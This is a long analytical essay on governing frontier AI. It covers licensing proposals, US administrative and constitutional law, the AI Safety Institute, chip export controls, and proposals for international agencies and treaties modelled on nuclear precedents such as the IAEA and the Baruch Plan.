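*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for considering whether to license general-purpose models whose capabilities could threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Such capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly through theft, leaks and copying. The paper therefore called for safety standards, reporting that would show regulators what companies were building, and a way to make companies comply. The options for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, to an authority with the power to fine, to licensing.

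Under a deployment licence, a company would have to show that it had met the safety standards before releasing a model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require the company to protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before training. Anderljung and colleagues thought a development licence might be necessary because companies use models internally, and try them out on paid testers, well before release. They pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and to the federal programme under which most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

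"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) argued that licensing made sense only for the riskiest work and could be excessive for the models of the time. It admitted that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute, and warned that an agency without expertise could end up serving the industry it oversees. It left open which agency should enforce the standards. A footnote calls this a very important question but says "We do not here opine" on it.

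The paper has that gap even though its listed contributors included two people who worked at the law firm Akin Gump and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. It notes that not every contributor endorsed every claim. A year later, *Certified Safe* (2024) listed the head of OpenAI, the head of the RAND Corporation and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley as supporters of licensing, but reported that nobody had published a detailed scheme and assessed whether it would work. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, also found more organised work on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals.

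### From a statute to an enforceable rule

American agencies can do only what Congress has authorised by statute. Congress has passed such a statute for each of the industries that Anderljung and colleagues cited as precedents. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to run a commercial reactor without a licence, and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids the sale of a new drug without approval. No federal statute forbids anyone to train or release a general-purpose AI model. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives customers about its model, and the Food and Drug Administration can review a model sold as a medical device, but neither can require a licence for the model itself.

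If Congress forbade the release of frontier models without a licence from the Commerce Department, the department would have to write the detailed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it would normally publish a proposal, invite comments (usually for one or two months), answer the significant ones and publish a final rule with its reasons. A White House office also reviews important rules. This process commonly takes more than a year, while AI companies release new leading models every few months. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regular, technically informed updates to the requirements, but each binding update would ordinarily go through the same procedure unless Congress provided a shorter one. The department could issue guidance faster, but guidance isn't legally binding on companies.

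Companies could then challenge the rule in court. A judge would ask whether the department had the authority, whether it followed the procedure, and whether its reasons were good enough. Courts strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. If the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the department would have to explain why it did not set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^27, and the industry would already have filed comments describing smaller models with similar abilities.

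Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term, and courts must respect that. Judges would therefore decide what "frontier model" means if a bill left it undefined. The Commerce Department would make most of that choice if Congress told it to define the term by rule, taking computing power and capabilities into account.

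Two other decisions within days of *Loper Bright* matter almost as much. In *Jarkesy* the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose fines for fraud, because defendants have a right to a jury. That casts doubt on some of the administrative fines that AI proposals rely on. In *Corner Post* it held that the six-year limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule first injures the company that sues, so a start-up founded in 2035 could challenge an AI rule issued in 2028.

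Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over something of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an old provision on emissions did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push electricity producers from coal to other fuels. The Court had blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers in January 2022, and it stopped President Biden's cancellation of student debt in 2023. A president who tried to base AI licensing on an older law about product safety or military supply would probably lose for the same reason. An explicit licensing statute would remove most of this problem.

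Even an explicit statute would have to comply with the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech makes it especially hard to justify requiring official permission to publish. Federal rules required Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. In his case, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, partly because cryptographers exchange ideas in source code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the constitutional question remained unresolved.

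A trained model is harder to describe as speech, because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. A licence based on whether a model could help make a weapon would be easier to defend than one based on the opinions the model expressed. Disclosure rules can also conflict with the First Amendment, because they compel companies to speak. In September 2024, an appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle content such as hate speech.

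*Loper Bright* had not yet been decided in July 2023, but *West Virginia* was a year old and the Bernstein dispute more than twenty, and an administrative lawyer would probably have raised both. The preconditions that Anderljung and colleagues set for strict enforcement cover standards, expertise, innovation and the burden on smaller companies, but not statutory wording or free speech. Despite this omission, none of their recommendations rests on a false view of the law. Dafoe's 2018 programme was further from the problem. He asked about legal tools for closing off AI research, but not which agency would hold them or how a court would treat them.

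### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

An agency whose rules hold up in court can still fail at its job. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether regulators could make the four most popular tools work. The eleven researchers, mostly at Stanford, include lawyers and computer scientists. They deliberately set aside whether Congress would pass any legislation, and looked for rules that fail to address the harm they target and goals that conflict once they are written down. For example, protecting personal data can make it harder to check a system for racial bias.

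Disclosure, which means giving information to the public, is the easiest tool to set up, because the agency can demand whatever is relevant and leave companies to collect it. It works best when readers can understand the information and act on it, and when someone can check it. Company accounts meet these conditions fairly well, since analysts interpret them and shareholders sue over false ones. Food labels meet them less well. After federal agencies gave up random sampling, a government audit office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The government has also struggled to disclose its own use of AI. A 2020 order told federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection initially left out its facial scanning. Some disclosures may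 be impossible, because researchers have no agreed way to explain why a large model gave a particular answer.

Registration gives the government information, which Guha and colleagues value mainly because it would let an agency match accident reports to a particular system, as the FDA does with medical devices. It is hard to decide who must register. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because smaller models keep improving and users can add abilities after release. Test scores are another option, and the Center for AI Policy's model bill included a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. But developers can train a model to do well on a test, or adjust it to fail one and escape the rule.

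An agency also has to punish those who don't register or report. One study found that almost 55% of the clinical trials in its sample had broken federal reporting rules. Penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them.

Licensing has all the difficulties of registration, and the agency must also decide in advance what counts as safe. Crash tests imitate common road accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. Developers update models often, so the agency must also say which changes require a new licence. The FDA has the most relevant experience. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices containing AI and was experimenting with approvals that cover planned updates. But those devices do narrow jobs, and even for drugs the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. A new AI agency would have to work with, or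 absorb parts of, at least eight existing regulators of matters such as housing, consumer lending and self-driving cars. It would also need staff, but fewer than 1% of people finishing doctorates in AI in 2022 entered public service. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the article, warns that licensing could make the public less safe if the cost drove out smaller groups doing useful safety research.

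Auditing means checking that a system complies with a rule or standard. No federal agency has the staff or position to do it, and private auditors often depend on fees from the companies they inspect. Guha and colleagues want the government to explore ways of supervising private auditors. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but is voluntary. A company would therefore not break the law by choosing a lenient auditor.

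Supporters of licensing have good answers to some of these objections. Guha and colleagues feared that registration could overwhelm an agency, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone held more than 120,000 models. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that only a few companies could afford frontier training runs, each at most once or twice a year. An agency could handle that many, provided that smaller models stay less dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues also proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Their main argument for licensing is that a fine comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. Liability, which many legal scholars prefer, has the same drawback.

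The two sides disagree less about biological weapons than they seem to, because they share a standard. Anderljung and colleagues had already accepted that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk. Guha and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with Wikipedia and found that the two gave substantially similar pointers. The facts have changed since that comparison. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

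Supporters of licensing can also start with broad principles and add detail as testing improves. A later paper on frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), drew on decades of scholarship about regulation to examine this choice. A principle such as "keep the risk acceptably low" avoids the problem of writing tests for a technology nobody fully understands. But it gives officials more discretion over who gets a licence, and judges distrust such discretion when speech is at stake.

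The objection about staff and institutions is the hardest to answer, because even a well-designed licence needs people to review the applications. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, complained that officials filled AI posts almost entirely with technologists. Congress required the twelve leaders of one task force to be technical experts, and asked them to study a shared computing resource for researchers. Whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out was a question for economists, and the task force gave the underlying problem two paragraphs in a 104-page report. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, was criticising officials in Washington rather than researchers in Oxford. The preference for technical over institutional knowledge was common well beyond the early AI governance community.

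### A reporting duty with a borrowed legal basis

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows that a government can impose reporting requirements on AI companies without a new statute. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their safety-test results and how they protected the finished model from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

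A president can't impose such a duty on private companies by order alone, so the White House relied on the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first. It also lets the government demand information about the industries that national defence depends on, and the Commerce Department had long used that power to survey military suppliers. Critics doubted that the power covered continuing reports on a commercial product, and no court settled the question.

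The act's information power let the department learn that a model had failed a safety test, but not delay the release. The maximum fine for wilfully refusing to answer is $10,000, or 0.01 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run, although an executive could also face up to a year in prison. The department began collecting reports in early 2024 and in September proposed a rule to make them quarterly. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

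Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, had published his plan four months earlier. He described frontier AI regulation as established government policy in the United States and expected it to grow in small steps. Notice of a training run could become a risk assessment and eventually advance approval. Reports on data centres could lead to inspections, and sharing test results could lead to a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. He thought the existing structures would create pressure to close loopholes.

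These steps are administratively small, but American law treats a duty to inform very differently from a duty to obtain permission. The Defense Production Act gave Belfield's plan a legal basis for requiring disclosure, but almost certainly not for requiring permission. He expected the full arrangement to take years or decades, and he was also writing about Europe, where the duties on general-purpose models rest on legislation and outlasted changes of government. For the American part of the plan, a specialist would have asked which statute supported each step.

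The order's drafters almost certainly knew its weakness. They used an old statute because Congress had not passed a new one. Early writers had thought less about this weakness. Dafoe asked whether agreements between states would last, but not whether a rule made by one branch of one government would.

### Three ways to explain a government decision

An agency's influence over other agencies is harder to study than its legal powers, because no document records it. The usual starting point is *Essence of Decision* (1971), in which the political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, each based on a different model.

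The rational actor model treats a state as one person with goals, options and a view of the consequences. On this account, the United States chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis because it put pressure on Moscow at less risk than an air strike. Most early models of AI races treat states the same way.

In the organisational process model, a government is a collection of large organisations, each following its own routines. Leaders can start or stop a routine but can't easily invent one. Soviet crews in Cuba built missile sites to the layout they used at home because it was the one they knew. A sensible planner in Moscow would have avoided that layout, because it helped American analysts recognise the sites from the air.

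In the governmental politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and influence. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's military chiefs wanted an air strike, his defence secretary favoured a blockade, and the outcome depended partly on who persuaded whom. The model is the main source of the idea of bureaucratic politics, which scholars have since applied to many other governments, for example to study bargaining among Chinese ministries.

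Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents appoint these officials and decide whose advice to take, so blaming bureaucracy for a decision can excuse the president responsible for it. The models are also easy to fit to events after the fact, so a fair comparison has to include what each one fails to explain.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the international AI safety summit in Britain. The Commerce Department created it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), without a statute of its own. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release. Its first director left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation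 and said national security had been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models and remained the industry's main contact in government. It also became responsible for assessing foreign systems.

The rational-choice explanation is that the two governments had different goals. The first worried about dangerous models and created an institute to test them. The second worried more about regulation and competition with China, so it changed the institute's purpose. This explains the timing well, but it does not explain why a government worried about catastrophe gave the institute so little money (Congress provided at most $10 million for it in 2024), or why a government hostile to AI safety rules kept the testing staff at all.

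NIST's routines explain more of what the institute did from day to day. NIST did not want to regulate. It measures things, convenes companies and publishes voluntary standards, so the institute formed a consortium of more than 200 organisations, published draft guidance and tested models with the developers' consent. An organisation used to inspecting factories would probably have behaved differently, whatever its leaders wanted. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with links to effective altruism, because they feared it would damage the agency's reputation for neutrality. He got the job the following month. The testing continued under the new name, and in September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

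Bargaining explains the institute's place in the government and its survival. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary safety testing, but gave testing for nuclear risks to the Energy Department and classified tests of cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency. Both had classified information, laboratories and budgets that NIST could not match. That year a Senate committee and a House committee each approved a bill to give the institute a basis in law, and dozens of companies and nonprofits asked Congress to pass such a law, but neither bill passed.

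The institute entered 2025 with no statute establishing it and without the cabinet secretary who had created it. It still had allies in the industry, because companies preferred one expert federal contact to several. It seems to have stayed open by changing its name and mission. The new name dropped the word "safety", which the new administration disliked, and the new mission included studying Chinese models, work that officials worried about China could support.

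Krasner's objection is a strong one here, because the institute would probably have kept its name if the election had gone the other way. But the election mattered as much as it did because no statute had established the institute. A commerce secretary can rename an office that an earlier secretary created. If Congress had established the institute and fixed its duties, Lutnick would have needed Congress to change them, though he could still have given it few staff and little attention.

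This is the clearest disciplinary gap among the American cases, because the relevant knowledge was already well established. *Essence of Decision* had been standard reading in political science for decades, and Dafoe had trained in the part of the discipline that uses it most, yet his programme left out rivalry between agencies. Perry and Uuk's question about mission drift came closer. Even without predicting the name or the date, a planner who expected each new administration to reopen its predecessor's arrangements would have pressed for a statute while the institute still had support in both parties.

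### Chips for China

Export controls on AI chips have the firm legal basis that the institute lacked, but agencies have still fought over them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad power to restrict sales abroad and exempts most of the rules from notice and comment. The Commerce Department issues the licences, but the State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications and can take disagreements to the president. Commerce also has to promote American exports, which gives it interests the others don't share. After the first broad controls in 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just below the threshold, as Guha and colleagues describe. The government restricted one of these, the H20, in April 2025 and reversed itself that July. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for a quarter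 of the revenue. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s to China. Commerce wrote the new licensing rule in January 2026, and the *Financial Times* reported in February that the State Department was holding up sales by pressing for tougher conditions. Nvidia's forecast in August 2026 still assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, though Beijing had also discouraged purchases. Carrick Flynn, one of the early Oxford group, recommended controls on chip-making equipment in 2020, so the founders' circle saw early that hardware would matter. Belfield's plan would have gone further by making access to advanced chips the reward for accepting safety rules. That plan requires a government to withhold chips consistently for years, but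 American departments have disagreed since 2025 about whether to withhold them at all.

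## Treaties and international agencies for AI

Belfield's plan also needs the agreement of governments other than that of the United States. A legislature can bind a company that objects to a law, but nobody can bind a state to a treaty it refuses to join, except through a few powers of the UN Security Council. Anyone who proposes an international AI agency therefore has to give each important government a reason to join, obey and stay.

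### How states bind themselves

Diplomats negotiate a treaty under instructions from their governments. They often settle the text by consensus, which lets one determined delegation weaken a clause for everyone. Signing usually signals only an intention to join, and a state becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty under its own constitution. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so thirty-four senators can stop any treaty. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a later president can usually withdraw from them.

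States sometimes ratify a promise and never carry it out. In Article 43 of the United Nations Charter (1945), members promised to negotiate agreements to make troops available to the Security Council. They have never concluded one, as the law professor Simon Chesterman observed in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025).

Parties also need to know whether the others comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectors, whose powers took years to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States withdrew its support. If a party breaks a treaty, there is no international police force to act, but the other parties can cut off trade or other benefits, or ask the Security Council for sanctions, which any of its five permanent members can veto.

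A treaty needs better inspections when states have more to gain by cheating or less to lose if caught. Suppose a state gains G by cheating undetected and loses S if the others catch it, and p is the chance that they do. It should expect to lose by cheating only if p is greater than G/(G + S). If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations, and if the gain is nine times the penalty, more than 90%. A government that expects the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the rest also expects to gain enormously from cheating. Only near-perfect inspection, or a penalty almost as large as the gain, would deter it. Two of Dafoe's conditions for cooperation, easy checking and weak incentives to cheat, correspond to a high p and a low G.

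### An organisation that starts small

Governments that can't agree on a treaty can still use soft law, and lawyers had worked out when they should. Olivia Erdélyi, who is at a law school in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, an American computer scientist, applied that work to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020). They took their definition of soft law from the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who measure an international rule by its precision, how far it obliges states, and whether it gives a third party power to interpret and apply it. A rule is soft to the extent that it is weak on any of these, so even a ratified treaty is partly soft if its duties are vague and it has no court.

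Hard law makes promises more credible, because breaking them has worse consequences, and it saves states from renegotiating the same questions. Soft law is quicker to agree, easier to change and less of a threat to a government's control over its own policy. Erdélyi and Goldsmith found arguments for both for AI. Violations will be hard to detect and one country's policy will affect others, which favours binding rules and a strong central body. But nobody knows what the rules should say, the technology affects national security, and governments rarely share information about technologies that could decide their fate.

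They concluded that a body with power to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would regulate better, but that states would not agree to one yet. Their International AI Organisation would instead begin as an informal body in a neutral country, issuing recommendations and standards. It could acquire binding powers once states agreed on its purpose and membership. They also accepted that an existing body, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), might do the job.

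This proposal starts from the limits of state consent that critics later accused the field of ignoring. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also describe "actor mismatch", in which groups that are powerful at home but had no influence on the international negotiations refuse to accept the result. AI companies with friends in the US Senate could easily become such a group. The plan is weakest in its move from soft to hard law. Soft law sometimes leads to a treaty, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith acknowledge that many informal arrangements stay informal.

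### Four institutions

By 2023 political scientists were themselves writing much of the work on international institutions for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had eleven authors, including six political scientists, among them Dafoe and Snidal, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Five of the eleven had ties to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that the proposed institutions would oversee. The paper lists the jobs that might need doing internationally and groups them into four models.

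| Institution | Job | Precedent | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Persuading states to join; keeping standards current |
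| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved societies access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models; drawing talent from the companies |

According to Ho and colleagues, the climate panel's recent assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. There is no comparable body of research on advanced AI. Ho and colleagues worried that a commission representing every region and political interest might fail to agree on anything, and suggested that smaller, less official panels might respond faster.

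Their answer to the problem of consent is modelled on bodies that states obey out of self-interest. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and many countries that don't belong to it follow them. States can close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. Similarly, governments could refuse AI products from countries that an international body had not certified, or require certification for access to computing power.

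Compliance checks range from the least intrusive, such as self-reporting under the Paris climate agreement, through ICAO's reviews of national regulators, to the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues thought states would find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks, because governments fear both undetected cheating and losing secrets to inspectors. They also saw that a club of allied states could decide quickly but might find it harder to recruit everyone else. Their paper already contains most of the later objections to international AI agencies, so it doesn't show a large gap in knowledge of law or politics. It explains what could attract states in general, but not what Washington or Beijing would demand in return for joining.

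### An atomic energy agency for AI

The IAEA, founded in 1957, became the most popular precedent. Dafoe included a similar agency among his models in 2018, and Chesterman argued for one in 2021. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea in June 2023. Belfield made one of the fullest proposals in September 2024. His International AI Agency would have the same three tasks as the IAEA: setting safety standards, monitoring compliance, and spreading the technology's benefits.

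He planned to build it in five steps. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then share their methods and results, and governments would turn the agreed methods into common standards at the regular AI summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Inspections of data centres would come last. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards only for research reactors and small power reactors, and by Belfield's count 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. A rival 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would have an agency certify countries, as ICAO does, instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres.

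Belfield answered three criticisms of the IAEA comparison. One was that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replied that the main governments already saw frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing would supply the missing evidence. Chesterman's account of the difference is more persuasive. By 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI had done nothing comparable by early 2025. Test results can inform officials who already want to act, but they are much less likely to create public pressure for a treaty.

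Critics also say that inspectors can't count software the way they count uranium. Belfield replied that training a frontier model is a very physical process. He projected that by 2030 a single training run could need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between six and fifty-nine manufacturers. A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker supports him. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the study as finding that the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty might shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed, if states concentrate on chips and develop verification methods in advance.

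Belfield's reply holds for the largest models, but only temporarily. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that first costs $100 million to train costs $1 million four years later, and far more groups can afford it. Chips also give off no detectable radiation, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. An inspection agency could monitor the most advanced models and delay the spread of a capability, but probably not prevent it.

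The remaining criticism is that the IAEA itself failed. Belfield answered that most assessments judge it successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Its record is mixed. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and states then gave the agency wider powers. Members of such an agency also have to decide how to respond to the violations it finds. In 1992 IAEA analysts found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but North Korea went on to build a bomb.

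### Draft treaties

Some authors went further and proposed treaties that limit computing power. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023. Two of the three worked at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns of threats to human survival. Most of the proposals apply special rules to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations, but the thresholds differ by up to a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil chose 10^21, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25.

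By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 with about 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent stories, and all four would have covered GPT-4. Bilge would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, just above GPT-4, and would leave everything between his two limits to a joint international laboratory. Governments would have to take work away from their own leading companies, a much larger concession than any government made in the domestic laws of 2024 and 2025. The EU's AI Act and California's law also set thresholds, but neither forbids training.

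The thresholds would also need regular revision as training became more efficient. Miotti and Wasil proposed a yearly meeting of the parties in Geneva, while other researchers wanted changes every couple of months. If every change needed fresh ratification, the treaty would always be out of date. International lawyers solved this problem long ago. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all of them without further ratification. It is less clear whether a government would accept such a vote on its AI industry.

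Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a computing threshold, audits above it, and a network of national safety institutes with authority to pause development if the risk is unacceptable. Britain's institute had said that tests could not yet certify a system as safe. A pause would therefore rest on a disputed judgement by one country's officials about another country's most valuable companies. Some lawyers prefer a framework convention, a treaty that states general aims and leaves the hard duties to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol came two years after such a convention.

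### Consent, overlap and private companies

States agree to treaties that suit them, which limits what even a well-drafted treaty can achieve. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance is therefore poor evidence that a treaty can restrain a government that wants to race ahead. States could still agree on AI where they share interests, such as keeping weapons designs from terrorists. But a proposal should therefore start from what each government would gain, whereas several of the draft treaties start from how much danger the world can tolerate.

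The choice of a single agency is also doubtful. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined in 2020 whether states should centralise AI governance. Hatz cites them for the view that it may instead emerge as a regime complex, a set of overlapping rules and bodies with no single one in charge. Political scientists had used the term since 2004 for subjects such as plant genetics. Cihon had written for Oxford's governance centre a year earlier, so this correction came partly from inside the early community. The prediction has held up well. The OECD, the G7, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the UN and private standards bodies have all issued principles or rules on AI. A company or government that dislikes one body's approach can turn to another, but the others can also continue if one fails.

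International organisations also leave little room for private firms, although firms build almost all the leading models. Chesterman calls the UN ill-suited, and often strongly opposed, to the direct participation of companies. In its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, the General Assembly called on states not to use systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but only encouraged companies to obey the law. International rules can still bind companies that aren't members. Airlines, for example, follow ICAO's standards because national regulators enforce them. This arrangement fails when a government cannot or will not control its own companies, which Chesterman thinks is increasingly the case with AI.

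His most serious objection is political. He wrote that "there is no appetite" for anything remotely as elaborate as the IAEA. Chesterman had himself called for such an agency and had worked as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy. It did not mention an agency, and asked Guterres only to propose an office to coordinate the UN's existing work.

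Belfield's replies, written that same month, address the comparison with nuclear energy but not the lack of political will. His five steps come closest to addressing that problem, because they require very little of governments at the start. But each later step depends on governments still wanting what the earlier steps were meant to achieve, and the American safety institute lost its original purpose within a year of his paper.

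### What nuclear history can teach

So many proposals borrow from nuclear history that Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed them systematically. She searched two databases of academic literature, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up the references. She kept works that drew lessons for AI from a nuclear case or theory, and left out those that merely discussed the comparison or made no recommendations. That left forty-three works on four problems:

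- how societies first try to control a new and transformative technology;
- security and strategy among rival states;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation within a country.

Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, avoid policies that failed, and discuss ambitious ideas more easily. They can also learn from the differences. For example, once they learn that nuclear inspection methods would not work on software, they can look for something physical to inspect, such as chips.

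Hatz's selection of works partly explains this result. Scholars who think nuclear history is a bad guide to AI are unlikely to write papers that draw lessons from it, so her review includes few of them. She also measures usefulness by what authors do with the comparison, not by whether their advice turned out well. Her review shows convincingly that a difference between the two technologies doesn't make a comparison worthless, but it cannot show how often the comparison has misled people, for example by making one central agency seem the natural goal.

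### The Baruch Plan

The most relevant nuclear precedent is a plan for international control that failed. In March 1946 a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the UN a revised version that barred states from using a veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first and setting up controls later. It refused to support Baruch's version when the UN's atomic commission voted in December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

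Waqar Zaidi, a historian whose doctorate was on attempts to internationalise aviation and atomic energy, studied this episode with Dafoe in 2021. By Hatz's account, they blame the failure on growing hostility between the two powers, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Secrecy was especially harmful because it kept officials from discussing the plan properly and damaged the trust that an agreement needed. But they also found that between 1944 and 1951 serious people considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, which suggests that a shock can briefly make radical proposals possible and that it helps to prepare such proposals in advance.

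Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), again in Hatz's summary, give more weight to one cause, the Soviet Union's view that the plan was an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look equally unfair to its rivals. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a similar AI treaty is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

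The two readings lead to different advice for advocates of AI control. If secrecy and bad timing defeated the plan, better diplomacy might have saved it, and advocates should prepare for the next crisis. But preparation achieves little if the cause was inequality, at least until the rivals are about equally strong or equally frightened. The Baruch Plan is a single case, a limitation Zaidi and Dafoe themselves stress, so it can't settle which reading is right. The order of steps in 1946 favours Boudreaux and colleagues, because the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection while the United States still held the only bombs.

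Belfield's proposal has the same weakness, because the United States and its allies control the supply of the chips that he would offer as a reward. China would accept inspection in return for chips that its rival could withhold again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also favoured the countries that were ahead, but the Soviet Union was one of them. An AI version would probably need China to help write the rules.

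The early community thus studied diplomatic failure closely, working with a professional historian. In 2015, Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret. In 2022, Toby Ord used Soviet spying on the American bomb project to argue that nobody should count on a secret lead to leave time for safety work. The community's work on domestic politics included no comparable studies.

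### What governments have agreed

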